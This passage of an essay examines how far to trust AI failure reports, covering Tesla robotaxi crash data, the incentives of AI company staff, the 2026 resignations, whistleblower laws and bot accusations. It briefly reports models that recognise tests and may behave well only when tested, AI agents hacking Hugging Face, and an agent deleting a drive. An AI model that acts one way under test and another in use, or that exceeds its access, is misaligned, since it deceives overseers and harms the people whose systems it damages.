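The two figures may not measure the same thing, however. Companies must report even trivial robotaxi crashes to NHTSA. Of the five most recent crashes, one was a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla, and in two others the car backed into an object at 1 or 2 miles per hour. Human drivers have many such bumps that nobody records. The robotaxis also drove on city streets, where all cars crash more often than on highways. But not every crash was trivial. One robotaxi hit a fixed object at 17 miles per hour, and Tesla revised its report of a July 2025 crash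 to add that somebody had gone to hospital.

Tesla withholds its descriptions of robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, so people who defend or attack the robotaxis can't settle their disagreement by reading them. Senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote that Tesla was the only company to do so regularly. Some of the descriptions might help Tesla, for instance if a bus driver was at fault in one of the crashes. Because the company withholds all of them, readers can't infer that any particular one is damaging, and shareholders have no evidence that they would all clear the robotaxis.

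## Employees of AI companies

The nine data labellers who told Reuters how Tesla's software failed had all left the company by then. Employees of AI companies see test results, server records and unreleased models that outsiders can't examine, so they could write better failure reports than anyone else. But they draw a salary from the company, often own part of it, and work with people who believe in it. Some keep quiet about faults they recognise, while others gradually stop seeing them as faults. Laws that protect people who speak up can help only those who still recognise the faults.

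### Loyalty to an employer

Researchers use the term "organisational identification" for identifying with one's employer. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, asked whether it makes people willing to do wrong for the employer's benefit. One statement in their questionnaire was that the respondent would withhold negative information about the company's products from customers if it helped the company.

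The researchers expected strong identifiers to be more willing in general, but their two surveys supported this only for those who also believed strongly in returning favours. Many employees of AI companies owe their employer a lot, since it has given them interesting work and may soon make them rich. But the surveys measured what people said they would do, and someone who agreed on a survey might still refuse to hide a dangerous test result.

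Public criticism by staff doesn't always show that they feel free to criticise. An OpenAI employee wrote that he hoped GPT-4o would die, but the company had already tried to retire that model, and writing the same about its next model would have been riskier.

### Getting used to warning signs

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, a flight on which the shuttle broke apart and all seven crew members died. She described the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation come to accept as normal something that would have alarmed them at the start.

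Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would never damage them, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that enough rubber remained to seal the joint, and kept the shuttle flying. When later flights had similar or somewhat worse damage, they compared it with damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting, because the forecast was much colder than for any earlier flight. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers overruled them.

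Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules and hadn't knowingly gambled with lives. They sincerely came to think the damage was tolerable, partly because the shuttle kept returning safely. Those safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th, and even if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there was a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) that the first 24 would all succeed.

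Employees of AI companies may also be getting used to models that can tell when someone is testing them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that this had once been science fiction but was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Engineers are often right to stop worrying about an oddity once they have learned that it is harmless, but good test results can't show that this one is, because a model that recognises tests might behave well only in tests.

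### Shares, contracts and retaliation

Owning shares can also discourage employees from reporting faults. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that ordinary employees received more stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) while their companies were misreporting their finances. The companies that granted the most options were less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers. Managers may have granted the options to keep employees quiet, or employees with more options may simply have had more to lose by reporting.

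Employees also have good reason to fear retaliation. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees had revealed about 17% of them. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee claimed the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. Money could encourage employees to come forward. In healthcare, where the government often pays whistleblowers a share of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

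Employees of AI companies have unusually large sums at stake. Guggenheim wrote in *AI's Economic Reckoning* (July 2026) that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be billionaires or worth tens of millions. By September, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Employees who can't yet sell their shares have a strong reason to hold back bad news until after they sell.

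In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within days the company began releasing former staff from the promise. But the essayist gwern, a harsh critic of OpenAI, wrote that as of July 2025 it still had the power to stop former employees from ever selling their shares. Anyone with shares who is thinking of criticising OpenAI has to take this power into account, even if the company never uses it.

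Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about AI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. If he was right, outsiders couldn't tell from OpenAI's papers how worried its researchers were.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up a way to raise concerns anonymously, and not punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously.

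More recently, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), another safety employee resigned shortly afterward, though nobody has reported a connection. A company has to protect its secrets, and neither outsiders nor colleagues who weren't told the details can judge whether these dismissals were fair. Those colleagues may decide it is safer to say nothing.

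### Believing that one's own company is the safer one

In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of American students and 77% of Swedish ones thought they drove more safely than the median driver in their group. Similarly, employees of rival AI companies can each think their own company is the most careful, though at most one group can be right.

Anthropic exists partly because of the belief that it is more likely than its rivals to do good. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, explains how this belief can weaken the caution that inspired it. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and quit in about August 2026. If keeping Anthropic ahead is a service to the world, an employee can justify compromises on safety as necessary to stay ahead. Zarkesh was uneasy about how much it seemed to take before the company would make a decision that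 might put it behind.

An employee who thinks this way can accept every fact in a failure report and still give it little weight. If Claude breaks into a real company's computers during a test, the employee may reason, perhaps correctly, that a less careful company's model would have done more damage. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, wrote that Anthropic had so far avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's that summer, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But he attributed this partly to luck in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026).

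Executives can also agree with a warning in general while exempting their own company. Coxon had written that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about AI killing everyone, Amodei replied that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Coxon rejected this claim almost immediately.

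### How departures filter opinion

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to respond when an organisation gets worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which can keep critics inside long enough to be heard. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation in decline can lose its best critics early.

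Exit can also make the remaining staff look more confident. Suppose a company asks its 100 safety staff how likely its next model is to cause a serious accident, and 20 of them leave over the following year:

| Estimated chance of an accident | Staff at the start | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| 20% | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 60% | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The average estimate falls from 15% to about 10%, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything new. If managers pick five safety staff at random to review the model, the departures also cut the chance of including at least one of the most worried people from 42% to 12%. An employee who relaxes because his colleagues seem calmer than last year is treating the loss of the doubters as good news about the model.

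An outsider can correct for this by adding the leavers' opinions back in. In the example, the leavers averaged 34.5%, and including them restores the original average of 15%. In reality, worried people are more likely to explain publicly why they left than people who left for a better salary, so an outsider who listens only to public resignations will overcorrect. Departures can also leave the remaining staff more worried on average, for example if the most confident employees leave to start their own companies.

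OpenAI has lost many safety staff. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left by that August. In the summer of 2026, the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and two other former leaders of safety teams left (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*). Not all of them gave safety as their reason, and people change jobs often in this industry.

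Some people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Leike joined it soon after resigning. This may partly explain a difference Coxon saw after working at both companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understand the risks but feel locked in a race. If worried people move from one company to the other, surveys at both would show a large difference in opinion even if their models were equally dangerous.

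Few people leave Anthropic, according to Zarkesh. They may be content or waiting for their shares. Coxon told Time that colleagues stayed because they had accepted that the race was happening and thought all they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible.

### Employees speaking together

Employees who think they are alone in their doubts will probably keep quiet, even if many of their colleagues share them. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter supporting Anthropic, then under pressure from the US Department of War. They wrote that the effort to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). A public list of names shows readers how many people already agree.

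The largest such list so far is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of 28 July 2026. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It had over 1,100 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by early August, when Willison (2026) described it.

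Signing the statement was less risky than criticising an employer. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* notes that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which accused nobody of a particular failure and asked the government, not the companies, to act. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may have feared their managers, and others may just have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. A much larger share would presumably hide their names on a statement that their bosses opposed.

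The number of signatures shows that concern isn't limited to a few departing employees, but not what share of employees agree, because nobody knows how many saw the statement and decided not to sign. In September Pachocki himself wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

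### The resignations of autumn 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, and the post had over 115 million views by the next day. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) quotes his accusation that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

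He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes it hard to argue that he wanted to raise the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so later.

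Coxon's post was therefore mainly a forecast and didn't reveal a new failure of either company's product. The OECD's monitor still lists it under incidents and hazards, as *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). A researcher who counts entries without reading them could count the resignation as an accident.

Two people who still worked at Anthropic then supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he considered existing models low-risk. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."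 Neither man seems to have been too afraid to speak, though both were warning of a danger that Anthropic's leaders often discuss.

David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI was more specific. He had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that releasing products, looking for problems and then improving the guardrails "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This may well be true, but it doesn't address Robinson's complaint that the company improves its practices after something has gone wrong.

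Five days later Yoshua Bengio, one of the inventors of deep learning, called on employees who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He admitted that he had once fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and for years had played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with shipping the next model. He has a stake in whether these employees leave, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit that wants to hire them.

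Bengio conceded that employees have real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. Benton described colleagues who feared that less conscientious people would replace them. The review panel example above supports their concern, because a company that loses its eight most worried employees also loses most of its chances to hear an objection.

But Hirschman saw a danger in this reasoning. Writing about American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign, he noted that people in such a position can feel that the worse things get, the more they need to stay. An employee could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make him leave. He might also achieve more by threatening to leave than by leaving or staying quietly, if his managers would miss him. It is hard to judge from outside whether staff who stay have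 much influence. OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### Whether employees exaggerate the danger

Employees could also overstate the danger of AI. People who already believed that AI might end the world were more likely to apply to Anthropic, and once there they found colleagues who agreed. Benton defended Hubinger's sincerity by pointing out that he had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before anyone made money from language models. This is a good answer to the charge that Hubinger is advertising, but it also means that he was worried before he could have seen any of Anthropic's internal evidence. Outsiders therefore shouldn't assume that his 10% estimate is based on that evidence.

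Marks's remark about senior staff is open to the same doubt. Senior employees may worry more because they know more, or because they joined earlier, when AI companies were small and attracted mostly people with strong views about the technology.

Some critics suspect that talk of extinction is marketing, because it makes a product sound powerful. Leading companies might also gain from a coordinated slowdown if it held back the rivals behind them. Coxon lost his shares, which is evidence against this motive in his case but not in the case of executives who issue the same warnings and keep theirs. People who leave can acquire a different stake. Benton was about to join METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks and whose work matters more if the risks are large. Zarkesh became more critical during three months of conversations with people outside Anthropic, including many who work on AI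 safety or report on it. Such people can influence someone's opinions as much as colleagues can.

Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. So the worry isn't limited to people who work at AI companies, though only about 17% of the researchers invited took part. Hubinger's estimate is also gloomier than the similar percentages suggest, because it covers only the next ten years, while the survey questions set no deadline.

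An employee can exaggerate the danger of AI while discounting his own employer's faults. If he thinks that AI is terrifying and that his company is the only careful one, he may warn the public about superintelligence and still excuse a particular failure in the company's latest model. Employees' accounts of what they saw therefore deserve the most weight, especially when those accounts embarrass the employer. Working at an AI company is much less of an advantage in predicting what will happen in ten years.

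### What whistleblower laws cover

The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they worried about involved nothing illegal. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars companies that have trained very large AI models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also protects those employees when they report breaches of the law itself, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks.

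The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, but needn't be right. If he sues and shows that his report contributed to his dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. A company can't use a contract to prevent these reports, so a promise like the one OpenAI used to demand wouldn't block them. The largest developers must also let staff report anonymously inside the company and send those who do monthly updates on the company's response.

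The protection has several limits:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who stumbles on the same danger may have to rely on weaker general laws, and contractors fall outside it.
- It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't cover a post on X or a call to a journalist.
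- A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that wipes customers' drives would rarely qualify.

California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, is broader in some ways. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and it covers people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

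None of these laws would have given much protection to Coxon, who warned the public about a danger he expected and didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. SB 53 also wouldn't protect an engineer who revealed that a chatbot had become worse at programming and that the company was telling its customers otherwise.

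## Accusations that critics are bots or paid

Soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, dozens of accounts on X began attacking people who warn about AI, including former employees of AI companies. Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) records that these accounts called the warnings a paid influence campaign. People make similar accusations on product forums, where a user who complains that a chatbot has got worse may get replies calling him a bot or saying that a rival company pays him.

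When someone reports that an AI agent deleted their drive and is accused of being a bot or a paid critic, readers stop asking whether the deletion happened and start asking who the person is, which is often harder to find out. The person can't settle this with a denial, because a bot, a paid commenter and an honest victim are all about equally likely to write "I'm a real person". Further proof may not help much either. Bank statements, for example, would show only that nobody paid the person through those accounts.

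A critic accused of being a bot or being paid can usually answer better with more evidence about the failure than with evidence about himself. If he posts a prompt that reliably makes the chatbot fail, readers can try it themselves, and it hardly matters who he is. If he reports something that only he saw, readers depend on his honesty, and it is fair to ask about his money and motives.

### Four claims that people run together

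Someone who calls a critic a "paid bot" may mean that software runs the account, that somebody pays the speaker, that the speaker has an interest he hasn't disclosed, or that several accounts are secretly working together. These claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Weak evidence that people often offer |
|---|---|---|
| The account is automated | Posting at a pace or at hours that no person could keep up; the platform's own records | An odd username, a borrowed photo, stilted prose |
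| The speaker is paid | A contract, a record of payment, an admission | Enthusiasm, or repeating a company's arguments |
| The speaker has an undisclosed interest | Proof of the shares, job or grant, and of the failure to mention it | A former employer, or a friend at a rival company |
| The campaign is coordinated | Shared instructions, or accounts that repeatedly post the same unusual wording together | Many people saying similar things after the same event |

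Automation, payment, concealment and coordination can each occur without the others. A hobbyist can run an automated account without being paid, and a consultant can disclose who pays him. The #keep4o protesters coordinated in public, with about a tenth of their posts devoted mainly to organising, which people can do without pay or automation.

Each claim also affects a failure report in a different way. If an account is automated, its story may not come from anyone who saw the failure. Ten coordinated accounts should count as fewer than ten independent reports. Payment or a hidden interest gives the speaker a reason to exaggerate, or to report only what suits the person paying. Disclosing the interest doesn't remove that reason, but it lets readers allow for it.

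A funded critic may still be right. If OpenAI paid a researcher to look for faults in Claude, his list would leave out ChatGPT's faults. Readers couldn't use the list to decide which product is better, but every fault on it might be real. A grant also doesn't show that the money created the opinion, because a foundation that worries about AI will look for researchers who already share its worries. In the Tesla cases, the short seller was wrong about sudden acceleration, but Elon Musk, who had a far larger stake, was right about the Spring crash.

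### Experiments on spotting bots

In *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) asked 151 participants to judge whether each of 24 Twitter accounts belonged to a human or a social bot, a software-run account that poses as a person. The researchers expected participants to call an ambiguous account a bot more often when they disagreed with its politics. They found this only among participants more familiar with social bots, not in the group as a whole.

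The researchers suggested that experienced users may say "bot" to express disagreement or discredit somebody. These users may also know more signs of automation, which would make it easier for them to build a case against an account they dislike. That would fit Kunda's view that people believe what they want when they can justify it. But a result that appears only in a subgroup is more likely to be a fluke, so this one needs repeating. The University of Duisburg-Essen (2021), describing this research, added that participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm opinions they already held.

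*Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (Yan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 656 participants, in which Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots. *Not our kind of crowd!* also found that partisanship distorts people's ideas of what bots are like and their ability to identify them.

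If loyalty to a product works like loyalty to a party, a devoted Claude user would tend to miss bots that praise Claude and mistake its real critics for bots. He would then overestimate Claude's independent support and underestimate the independent evidence against it. But the experiments used political profiles, and people may care less about a chatbot than about an election.

### Nine million accusations

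In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) studied accusations that people made unprompted on Twitter. They collected about 22 million English replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". After labelling 2,000 by hand, they trained a language model to identify replies that accused another user of being a bot, and it found about nine million.

Up to 2016, the words most closely associated with "bot" in these replies included "software", "script" and "machine", but from 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". Early accusers often meant accounts that posted the same greeting repeatedly, or companies that answered every complaint with the same sentence. By 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of posts that drew accusations were about political subjects such as vaccines and elections. In another large group, people called each other bots.

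The researchers then compared the accusations with scores from Botometer, a tool that estimates from an account's profile and behaviour how likely it is to be automated. They used 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots. If accusers were good at spotting automation, accounts with more accusers should have had higher scores. The correlation was weak, at 0.23 before 2017 and only 0.08 from 2017 on, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

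The researchers didn't compare accused accounts with other accounts, so the low correlation doesn't rule out that accused accounts are more automated. The number of accusers also depends on how many people see an account, so a famous human may collect more accusations than an obscure bot. Accounts that had disappeared by the time of the study had no score, and they may have included some of the most obvious bots. Botometer also makes mistakes, partly because bots change and partly because nobody knows for certain which accounts in its training data were bots. Assenmacher and his colleagues used the scores to test whether accusers used "bot" to mean the kind of account Botometer is designed to detect, not to count bots.

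People with better data have also found some accusations to be false. On the company's blog, Twitter's Yoel Roth described checking one set of alleged bots account by account and finding that none was automated or fake. Twitter had an interest in appearing free of bots, but Roth could see records that the accusers couldn't. In another case, CNN suggested that an account was fake partly because its profile photo showed a Brazilian model. Independent researchers writing in HuffPost agreed that the photo wasn't the user's, as is true of many real people's accounts, but found signs that the user was genuine.

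### Private suspicions

People who privately check whether an account is a bot have less reason to perform for an audience than people who publicly insult it. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) examined Botometer's records of these checks from September 2020 to June 2023. After excluding what looked like bulk research and scripts, the study covered about 1.2 million checks of 834,749 accounts.

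Botometer scores accounts from 0 to 1. Its users conventionally read 0.8 or more as clearly bot-like and 0.2 or less as clearly human. Only 16.5% of the checked accounts scored as clearly bot-like, while 31.5% scored as clearly human. Suspicion was more accurate when several people shared it. Among the 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day, 28.3% scored as clearly bot-like, and the median score was 0.63, compared with 0.35 for all checked accounts. By August 2026 Twitter had suspended 22.3% of these 801 accounts and an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts.

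When many people suspect an account of being a bot, that is some evidence that it is automated, but fewer than three in ten of even these accounts looked clearly automated. The suspensions are weaker confirmation than they seem, since a platform may also suspend an account because many people report it, or for abuse unrelated to automation. The account checked by the most people in a single day was Elon Musk's, in August 2022, when his dispute with Twitter over the number of bots was in the news.

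The earlier study's correlation of 0.08 could hide a real difference among the most heavily accused accounts if most accounts were accused only a few times. In Elmas's data, the correlation between the number of checks and the Botometer score was only 0.05 because 85% of the accounts had just one check. Yet the median score rose from 0.34 for those accounts to 0.62 for accounts with 50 or more checks.

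People's suspicions depended on what an account posted about as well as how it behaved. They disproportionately checked accounts that posted about politics, cryptocurrency or promotions, and rarely checked fans of Korean pop music, many of whom post often and repetitively. This may be because users of an English-language tool seldom meet those fans, but it also fits the idea that people suspect an account because of what it promotes. If so, a post that praises or attacks an AI company would attract suspicion however its author behaves.

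Botometer users also reported whether they thought an account was a bot, a human or a mixture, and why. Those who answered "bot" often described how much the account posted or repeated itself. Of the explanations for "human", 87.8% were claims of identity or connection, such as "this is my account" or "I know her". Most of these claims may have been true, but an operator could write the same sentences about his bot.

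### What language models have changed

The Botometer records end seven months after the launch of ChatGPT, so they show little about bots that write like people. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) tested what happens when bots imitate human writing, comparing software that judges accounts by the content of their posts with software that judges them by their history and behaviour.

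Katyal altered the bots' posts to use links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters as often as people do. Before the change, the content software ranked a random bot as more suspicious than a random human 84% of the time. Afterwards it did so 79% of the time, while the behavioural software did about as well as before. Content was still useful, since guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the alterations were crude compared with having a language model rewrite every post.

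Sounding like ChatGPT is weak evidence that an account is automated, and it is getting weaker. Good bots can avoid sounding like ChatGPT, and real people use chatbots to translate or tidy up what they write. Stella Laurenzo used Claude to write her 2026 audit of Claude Code's decline, but she was a real customer with real session files.

Relying on account history can also mislead readers. A person who opens an account to report a deleted drive has no history, and may look more suspicious than a bot whose operator has run it for years. When an account has no history, readers have to examine the report itself more closely.

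Elmas notes that people are individually poor at identifying automated accounts, but that their judgments of AI-generated content on Reddit were more reliable when combined. This works best if people judge separately, because when the first reply in a thread is "obvious bot", later readers may just be agreeing with it.

### Suspicion of people who praise AI products

On 8 September 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, commented on a discussion in a Reddit forum for Claude Code users that was full of praise for Codex, his own company's programming tool. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Says Bots Are Making Social Media Feel 'Fake'* reports that so many members were announcing their move to Codex that one asked whether it was possible to switch without posting about it.

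Lake (2025), in *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI*, quotes Altman's reaction to praise for Codex: "I assume it's all fake/bots". In the same sentence, Altman wrote that he knew Codex was growing strongly and the trend was real. He would have liked the praise to be genuine, whereas people usually doubt news they don't want to hear. He had seen growth figures that ordinary readers hadn't, and without them he might have dismissed an accurate account of what programmers were doing. Some programmers had good reason to switch to Codex, because faults in Anthropic's systems were making Claude worse at the time.

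Altman gave several possible reasons why the posts felt fake. Real people have started to write like language models, heavy internet users tend to change their opinions together, and social media sites reward posts that provoke a response. He thought there were probably some bots as well. Most of these explanations involve real people writing what they think or what they expect to be popular. He also said that other companies, which he didn't name, had astroturfed OpenAI, and that this made him more suspicious.

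Ordinary users suspect enthusiasts too. In 2025, quantumHazer complained in *Is HN flooded with AI-propaganda bots?* that newer accounts on Hacker News were praising AI tools uncritically and seemed like propaganda bots. A dispute in March 2026 concerned shannoncc's post *I'm 60 years old. Claude Code has re-ignited a passion*, which described being ready to retire and then staying up past midnight with Claude Code, as excited as in younger days. The post reached 1,086 points.

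overgard, in *Can we talk about AI Astroturfing?*, found this a little suspicious. The account was new, its name ended in "cc", which could stand for Claude Code, and about 800 points seemed a lot for a stranger enjoying a product. overgard was careful to say that people who disagreed weren't all industry plants.

None of the three signs is strong. Honest people also open new accounts when they have something to say, and "cc" may be somebody's initials. A marketer hiding a connection with Claude Code would probably keep it out of the username. The number of points is the best of the three signs, because people can buy votes, but the replies to *I'm 60 years old* suggest a simpler explanation, which is that many older programmers had strong feelings about the subject. One aged 50 wrote that such tools had revived his wish to create things, while another, in his sixties, said that AI agents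 had taken away most of his satisfaction in the work. A third felt that decades of expertise had lost their value.

These replies make it likely that the interest was real, but they don't establish who shannoncc was. The site's operators can investigate that better because they can see how accounts log in and vote. In its guidelines, Hacker News asks members to email the operators about such suspicions instead of posting insinuations. Other readers could leave the question open and lose little, since even an entirely sincere post by one delighted user is very weak evidence of how well Claude Code works.

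### Following the money behind AI safety

Rich donors support much of the work of AI safety groups. One of the largest funders, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2026, Curi (2026) reported on the movement's election spending in *AI safety money floods into political races*. These groups are therefore well funded, but critics often go further and describe them as a front for billionaires. That description implies that the donors have a hidden purpose and that the staff don't believe what they say, and neither follows from the size of the donations.

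Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks the AI safety movement for its connections. It compares AI safety experts to the people who worked against disinformation on social media, whom it regards as censors. It objects that the head of METR, which evaluates AI models, has argued for open borders, and that METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the US government. Someone deciding whether to give METR legal powers over companies might want to know about its politics and partners. But its head's views on immigration have no bearing on whether METR measured a model's abilities correctly, and RAND's funding is only indirectly connected to METR's results.

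Johnston, who runs an organisation critical of OpenAI, made a similar accusation against people who attack AI safety advocates. He collected over 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack on the advocates, such as calling them a "doomer cult". Each became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, AI companies or political groups opposed to regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, funds some of those groups.

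This is good evidence that people with a stake helped to spread the attacks, but weaker evidence that anyone directed them. Coxon's post was major news, so opponents would have responded at about the same time without coordinating. Johnston also searched for accounts promoting the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. He acknowledges that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, and that safety groups are themselves well funded and deserve scepticism.

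He concludes that the accusation applies to the accusers as well as their targets. If so, readers should be equally wary of both groups when they have to take someone's word. But they can't learn how dangerous AI is from either side's finances.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to look into who was funding its critics. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, legal demands for documents, in connection with the case.

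One was Encode, which had three full-time employees and supported SB 53, the California law on AI safety and whistleblowers. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that in early August OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. The legislature was still considering SB 53, and Calvin waited until the governor had signed it to tell the full story in October.

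The blogger thezvi is openly hostile to OpenAI's conduct in *OpenAI #15*, but reproduces the demands and both sides' statements at length. OpenAI demanded documents about any involvement by Musk in Encode's founding, funding or campaigns. It also demanded a list of all Encode's funders with dates and amounts, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

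Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave several reasons for the subpoenas. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case and, he said, had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it odd that a safety organisation would side with Musk, and wanted to know whether it was working with a competitor. He called subpoenas a routine way to gather facts, and said lawyers normally start with broad demands and then negotiate. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested changes to align it with other standards. The Decoder quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, asking whether the groups' backers held shares in competitors "worth billions of dollars".

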